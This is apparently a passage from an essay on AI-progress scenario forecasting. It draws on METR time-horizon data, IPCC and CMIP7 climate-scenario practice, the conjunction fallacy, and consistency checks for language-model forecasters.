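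If each measurement were accurate to within 10%, the four-month run would have almost no weight left. But METR's data are much less precise. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the test suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often makes a measurement uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If that is a 95% range and the errors in the two measurements are independent, the four-month run keeps 72% as much weight as the seven-month one, so runs that started out equally likely would end up at 42% and 58%. Both systems took many of the same tasks, so some of the error may cancel out, and the four-month run's share probably lies somewhere between almost zero and 42%.

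The AI Futures Project also calculated the doubling time from 1 April, when it says it published its model with a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and got about four months. It counted 3.2 months from then to GPT-5's release on 7 August, but the dates are 4.2 months apart, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. The trend implied by a single new system can therefore be fast or slow, depending on the start date the forecaster chooses.

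Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months by weighing METR's figures of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024. Scoring their runs against data from those years would make the range too narrow, because the same data would shape both each run's prior weight and its likelihood. Only results that came out after the forecasters set their ranges can safely be used as new evidence.

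A hasty correction would affect the slow runs most. Past horizons seem to have grown slightly superexponentially, so strongly subexponential runs fit them badly. If the likelihood of these runs were a fifth of the other runs', their share would fall from 10% to 2.2%. The AI Futures Project decided not to reduce their weight strongly for the poor fit, since the trend could change. This is sensible, because two years of unusually fast progress could otherwise remove most of the runs in which progress later slows.

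A forecaster who only partly trusts the data can raise each likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before applying the rule. With a power of ½, the 400 poorly fitting runs in the earlier example keep 19% of the weight instead of 7.7%. Choosing the power is a judgement, so readers should see the forecast with and without the adjustment.

Past data cannot settle some questions. Suppose two runs are identical until 2028, when a treaty slows AI progress in one but not the other. Everything observed before 2028 is equally likely under both runs, so reweighting them on that data does not change the relative weights the forecaster first gave them.

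## What climate scenarios and forecasting experiments show

AI scenario sets are too new for anyone to know how often their discarded paths come true, but climate researchers have been building, screening and retiring emissions scenarios since around 1990. Psychologists have tested how people judge the probability of detailed stories, and computer scientists have tested whether forecasters with coherent probabilities are more accurate.

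### Carbon-intensive futures missing from the IPCC's scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published a set of long-term emissions scenarios known as SRES and presented them as equally plausible. In *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer describes checking that claim with cross-impact balance, the scoring method she later helped combine with Markov chains.

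The scenarios differed in consistency. Some described trends that reinforced one another and could last, while others described unstable or transitional conditions. Some of the combinations the IPCC had presented as long-term futures were therefore unlikely to last, according to the method.

The test also found futures that the IPCC had largely left out. Scenarios with very carbon-intensive development, and possibly higher emissions than any in the SRES set, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when Schweizer changed the scores. The version of the study published in 2012 likewise concluded that the set underrepresented this kind of development. Schweizer could find this gap only by testing the full range of combinations, because checking the published scenarios for faults would not have revealed it.

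One result suggests that modellers should not drop an inconsistent path too quickly. The A1T scenarios, which had the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, became much more consistent when the researcher strengthened the assumed effect of global environmental policy on clean energy. She recommended including energy and emissions policy as explicit dimensions. An AI modeller who finds the combination of constrained progress and centralised development unstable should similarly check whether the model includes licensing and control of chips.

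However, a scenario's consistency is weak evidence that it will happen. Schweizer notes that observed emissions around the time of her study were tracking the highest rates the IPCC had considered, which seemed to support her finding. But by 2026, climate modellers had judged their highest pathway implausible, partly because renewable energy had become so cheap. A carbon-intensive world could be consistent with what experts believed in 2010 and still become unlikely once costs changed. AI modellers would have to redo consistency scores much more often, because prices and capabilities in AI change faster than in energy.

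### A combination that no model could solve

Climate researchers later wrote five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which describe how societies might develop during this century. In SSP3, nationalism revives, regions compete and countries cooperate little. Modellers then tried to combine each pathway with climate targets of varying strictness, using integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land use together. SSP3 with a strict target resembles the disputed AI pair because each half is possible but the two seem hard to combine.

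In 2018, Joeri Rogelj and colleagues reported results from six such models for a target of about 1.5 °C of warming in 2100. All six met the target under SSP1, in which societies turn towards sustainability, four met it under the middle-of-the-road SSP2, and none met it under SSP3. A year earlier, an overview by Keywan Riahi and colleagues had reported that the models could not meet even the weaker 2 °C target under SSP3.

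"No solution" means that a model could not meet the target within the limits its modellers had set, such as how fast countries can cut emissions. For SSP3, the modellers had also assumed that many countries would be slow to join a common climate policy. With different limits, the model might have found a solution. Riahi and colleagues therefore treated the failure as a sign of greater risk that the change could not be achieved, not as proof that it was impossible in the real world. A model can also solve a combination that no parliament would approve.

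Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the teams shared the SSP3 storyline and its policy assumptions. If those assumptions were too pessimistic, every model could have failed for the same reason.

Unsolved combinations can also distort averages. Suppose six models estimate the cost of meeting a target. Four find a solution, at an average cost of 2% of national income, and two find none. The 2% then describes only the models in which the target was easiest to reach, so readers also need to know how many models failed.

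An AI modeller whose simulation never produces constrained progress with centralised development should likewise report how many runs they tried, that none produced this combination, and which limits ruled it out. Entering 0% in the forecast would imply that the combination is impossible in the world, when the runs show only that the model didn't produce it.

### Why climate modellers retired their highest pathway

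In the RCP8.5 pathway, emissions rise enough to trap about 8.5 extra watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. SSP5-8.5 is its successor. Researchers used both pathways to study severe warming and to represent a world without climate policy.

The second use can badly mislead. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* compares RCP8.5 with the average of the IPCC's baseline scenarios, which reaches about 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. Progress in policy and technology has cut expected warming by about 0.7 °C relative to that average but by 1.7 °C relative to RCP8.5, so using RCP8.5 makes policy and technology look more than twice as effective. The article adds that nobody knows where in the baseline range the world was heading, or whether it was in the range at all.

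ScenarioMIP, which chooses scenarios for CMIP, an international comparison of climate models, made the formal decision. It released its proposal for public review in January 2025 and published the final design in April 2026. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judge the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible, given the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Some of the old low-emissions pathways were no longer viable either, because emissions in the 2020s had already departed from them.

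Climate researchers still need a severe case to study tipping points, extreme weather and how far known ways of adapting would work. The new design therefore includes a "High" scenario with emissions "as high as plausible", in which governments roll back climate policies and renewables may stop getting cheaper. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that it is neither business as usual nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios. Pielke, a critic of RCP8.5, draws the same contrast between the retired reference scenario and the new exploratory one. An AI team that keeps an extreme path as a stress test should label it just as clearly, or readers may use it as a baseline.

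According to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 even with a lower top emissions pathway, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. Cities therefore still have a reason to plan for 4 °C. Similarly, dropping an AI path with very fast progress does not rule out mass unemployment.

#### Plausibility without a number

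Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood. They give no probabilities, because researchers do not widely agree on the choices needed to estimate them, and they call plausibility a subjective judgement. They expect people to consider the scenarios at the edges less likely than those in the middle. This definition is enough for choosing what to simulate, but a forecaster could not use it to decide whether to keep a 0.7% path, since "non-negligible" might mean 5% to one reader and 0.1% to another.

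Part of the reasoning about the High scenario is that it would require burning considerably more fossil fuel than the known reserves that companies can extract with current technology and prices, but considerably less than the estimated total resources, which include undiscovered deposits and those too expensive to extract today. The scenario is thus physically possible but depends on changes in technology or prices. An AI modeller could similarly compare the chips a fast path requires with what existing factories can make and what new ones could add by the same date.

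The teams also found that SSP3 and SSP5, a pathway of rapid growth, could both lead to similarly high emissions. They preferred SSP3 for the High scenario because its societies would find adaptation harder, which makes it more useful for studying impacts. For another scenario, in which emissions stay high until mid-century and then fall quickly, they chose SSP5 because its fast technological development and strong international institutions make the fall easier to explain. They could keep both emission pathways by changing the society behind each one. A modeller who doubts a slow, centralised AI world can likewise try another cause of the slowdown before deleting that combination.

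#### A contradiction kept on purpose

All seven new scenarios leave out the damage that climate change does to farming, economic growth and ecosystems. This is plainly unrealistic in the High scenario, where the world warms severely without any harm to its economy. The designers left the damage out because other researchers will use the results to calculate it, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. Another reason is that the models lack the detail to represent most impacts well.

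Van Vuuren and colleagues state that their plausibility judgements depend on this assumption, which matters most in the high scenarios. They do not present the scenarios as complete descriptions of the future. Keeping a known inconsistency is reasonable here because it is labelled, serves as an intermediate step, and is expected to be corrected by someone else. The AI timeline simulations that assumed no deliberate slowdown could serve as a similar first step, as long as nobody treats their dates as a finished forecast.

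#### Checking scenarios against the record

Climate modellers also screen scenarios against past data. Under one rule, IAMC excludes a scenario if its emissions differ from the historical figures by more than 20% for 2010, 2015 or 2020, or by more than 30% for 2025. Where data sources disagree, IAMC uses the most permissive one to set the threshold.

AI modellers could copy the procedure but not the percentages. METR's measurements of AI time horizons are so imprecise that a 20% rule would reject many good runs. Climate modellers also have a longer record of a quantity that everyone measures in tonnes, while AI researchers still disagree about how to measure capability.

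Even good scenario data go out of date. In the previous round, about five years passed between the first scenario data in 2015 and the final climate model runs in 2020, and by then part of the projected period was already over. Such a delay is inconvenient in climate research, but it would make most AI scenarios useless.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda in terms that suggested she was politically active. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% of participants chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

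Some critics suggested that participants had read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Another Tversky and Kahneman experiment, published in 1983, avoids that problem and is closer to scenario work. At a 1982 conference, they asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Nobody saw both versions. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high.

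The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving forecasters a reason for it. Added detail can have the same effect in AI scenarios. "Progress slows while one company controls development" sounds odd. "After a serious accident, governments license AI developers, progress slows and one company controls development" sounds more believable, but it must be less likely, because it is only one of the ways the shorter description could come true. A panel may therefore wrongly reject the shorter description or give the longer one too much probability.

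Asking about frequencies instead of probabilities makes this error less common. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about men in a health survey, 65% of participants rated a man as more likely to be over 55 *and* have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. An AI panel could be asked in how many of 100 imagined futures progress is constrained, and then in how many *of those* development is centralised. A second number larger than the first would be an obvious mistake.

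Leaving stories out would create a different problem, because people also neglect extremes. Granger Morgan and Max Henrion summarised ten studies in which participants gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The ranges should have missed about 2% of the time, but they missed between 5% and 50% of the time, with a median of 30%. The questions were mostly about facts such as populations and dates, so the figures do not transfer directly to AI. But they are a reason to doubt a panel that confidently gives everything outside its main scenarios a combined 1% chance.

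In a study of US electricity demand in 2050, Schweizer tried to counter this overconfidence by looking for reasons demand might be extremely high or low. In the high case, widespread use of long-range plug-in hybrid cars alone added about 40% to a simple projection of past trends. In the low case, efficiency improvements avoided 40% of expected demand. Her range was much wider than the projections in two official outlooks, neither of which considered significant technological change by 2030. Nobody can yet say whether the wider range was better, but the study identified specific possibilities that the outlooks left out.

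An AI panel can get both benefits by first writing stories to discover how a path might happen, then estimating the probability of the path's short description. It can then divide that probability among the stories and a remainder for routes nobody thought of.

### Giving more weight to coherent forecasters

Some researchers have used incoherent answers to decide whose forecasts to trust. They ask each person about several related events, measure how far the answers break the rules of probability, and give more weight to people whose answers break them less. They may also replace each person's answers with the nearest coherent set.

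Guanchun Wang and colleagues (2011) tested a method of this kind on nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. The method produced more accurate forecasts than simpler ways of combining the estimates. They tried two measures of a person's reliability, the coherence of their answers and their closeness to the group's consensus. The second measure is risky for unlikely paths because it gives less weight to the few people who take such a path seriously, even when they have good reasons.

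Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2013) asked people a few extra questions in order to adjust and weight their answers. In data from two studies, this improved accuracy over a plain average by 30% at best. AI forecasters could use the method now, since it does not require waiting for any event to happen.

Adjusting probabilities to make them coherent can produce strange results. Suppose a forecaster gives constrained progress a probability of 9%, and constrained progress with centralised development a probability of 12%. This is incoherent because the second scenario is a case of the first and can't be more likely. The smallest correction, measured by squared changes, sets both to 10.5%. But that implies development is centralised in *every* constrained world, which the forecaster may never have believed. It would be better to ask the forecaster how often constrained worlds are centralised.

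### Consistency checks on language models

Teams increasingly use language models as forecasters, and a program can easily put hundreds of related questions to a model. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten checks that use such questions. In one, the model gives the probability that an event happens and the probability that it does not, which should add up to 100%. In another, it gives the probability of A, of B given A, and of both together, and the first two should multiply to give the third. An AI modeller needs this second check for a scenario that combines constrained progress with centralised development.

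They measure an inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The measure is zero when p and q add up to 1. For answers of 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check.

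The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, but the threshold can still be too lenient for rare paths. Suppose a model gives a path 0.7% and its opposite 98%, leaving 1.3 percentage points unaccounted for. The guaranteed profit is about 0.0034, twenty times what the same gap would produce around 50%. The forecasts still pass because this is only a third of the threshold, even though the missing probability is nearly twice what the model gave the path. A modeller interested in rare paths should set a lower threshold.

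#### Consistency and accuracy

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 generated from news articles, all with known answers from mid-2024. The models tested included versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. They excluded forecasters that scored worse than always answering 50%.

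The table shows how strongly forecasters' inconsistency correlated with their inaccuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose in perfect proportion, and a negative correlation would mean that less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check, scored by guaranteed profit | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A, B given A, and both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Three-step version of the same check | 0.78 | 0.75 |
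| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of the same question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks were the most informative, probably in part because they are hard to pass by accident. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and wording but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Some of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. General ability does not seem to explain all of it, since errors on a standard knowledge test had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. But the sample of forecasters was small, and Paleka and colleagues do not claim that the pattern will hold for later models.

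Even OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check on opposites 58% of the time and the conditional check 41% of the time on the website questions. On the news questions, it failed the conditional check 66% of the time. The models are about two years old, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems, but they are still a reason to run the checks before using a language model to fill in hundreds of scenario scores or probabilities.

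#### Repairing the answers

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its answers with the closest ones that were consistent with each other. Repeating this correction made the model more consistent on the checks used in the correction, but did not reliably improve its results on other checks or its accuracy.

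This is consistent with the gains from weighting people by coherence. Weighting combines what many people know and favours those whose answers already fit together, perhaps because they have thought about the subject. Correcting one model's numbers adds no knowledge about the world. For AI forecasters, the evidence is therefore stronger for using coherence to choose among sources than for forcing a single source to be coherent.

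A forecaster can also pass every check without understanding causes. One may believe that slow progress always destroys a monopoly and another that it always preserves one, yet both can give probabilities that fit together. A panel can describe a believable chain of causes and attach impossible numbers to it. A program can find those numbers, but people who know about chips, markets and law have to judge the causes.

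Most of the tested questions resolved within months, but AI scenarios often look years or decades ahead. For longer forecasts, Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 consistency checks from 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028. Once the answers are known, researchers can see whether the most consistent models were also the most accurate over several years.
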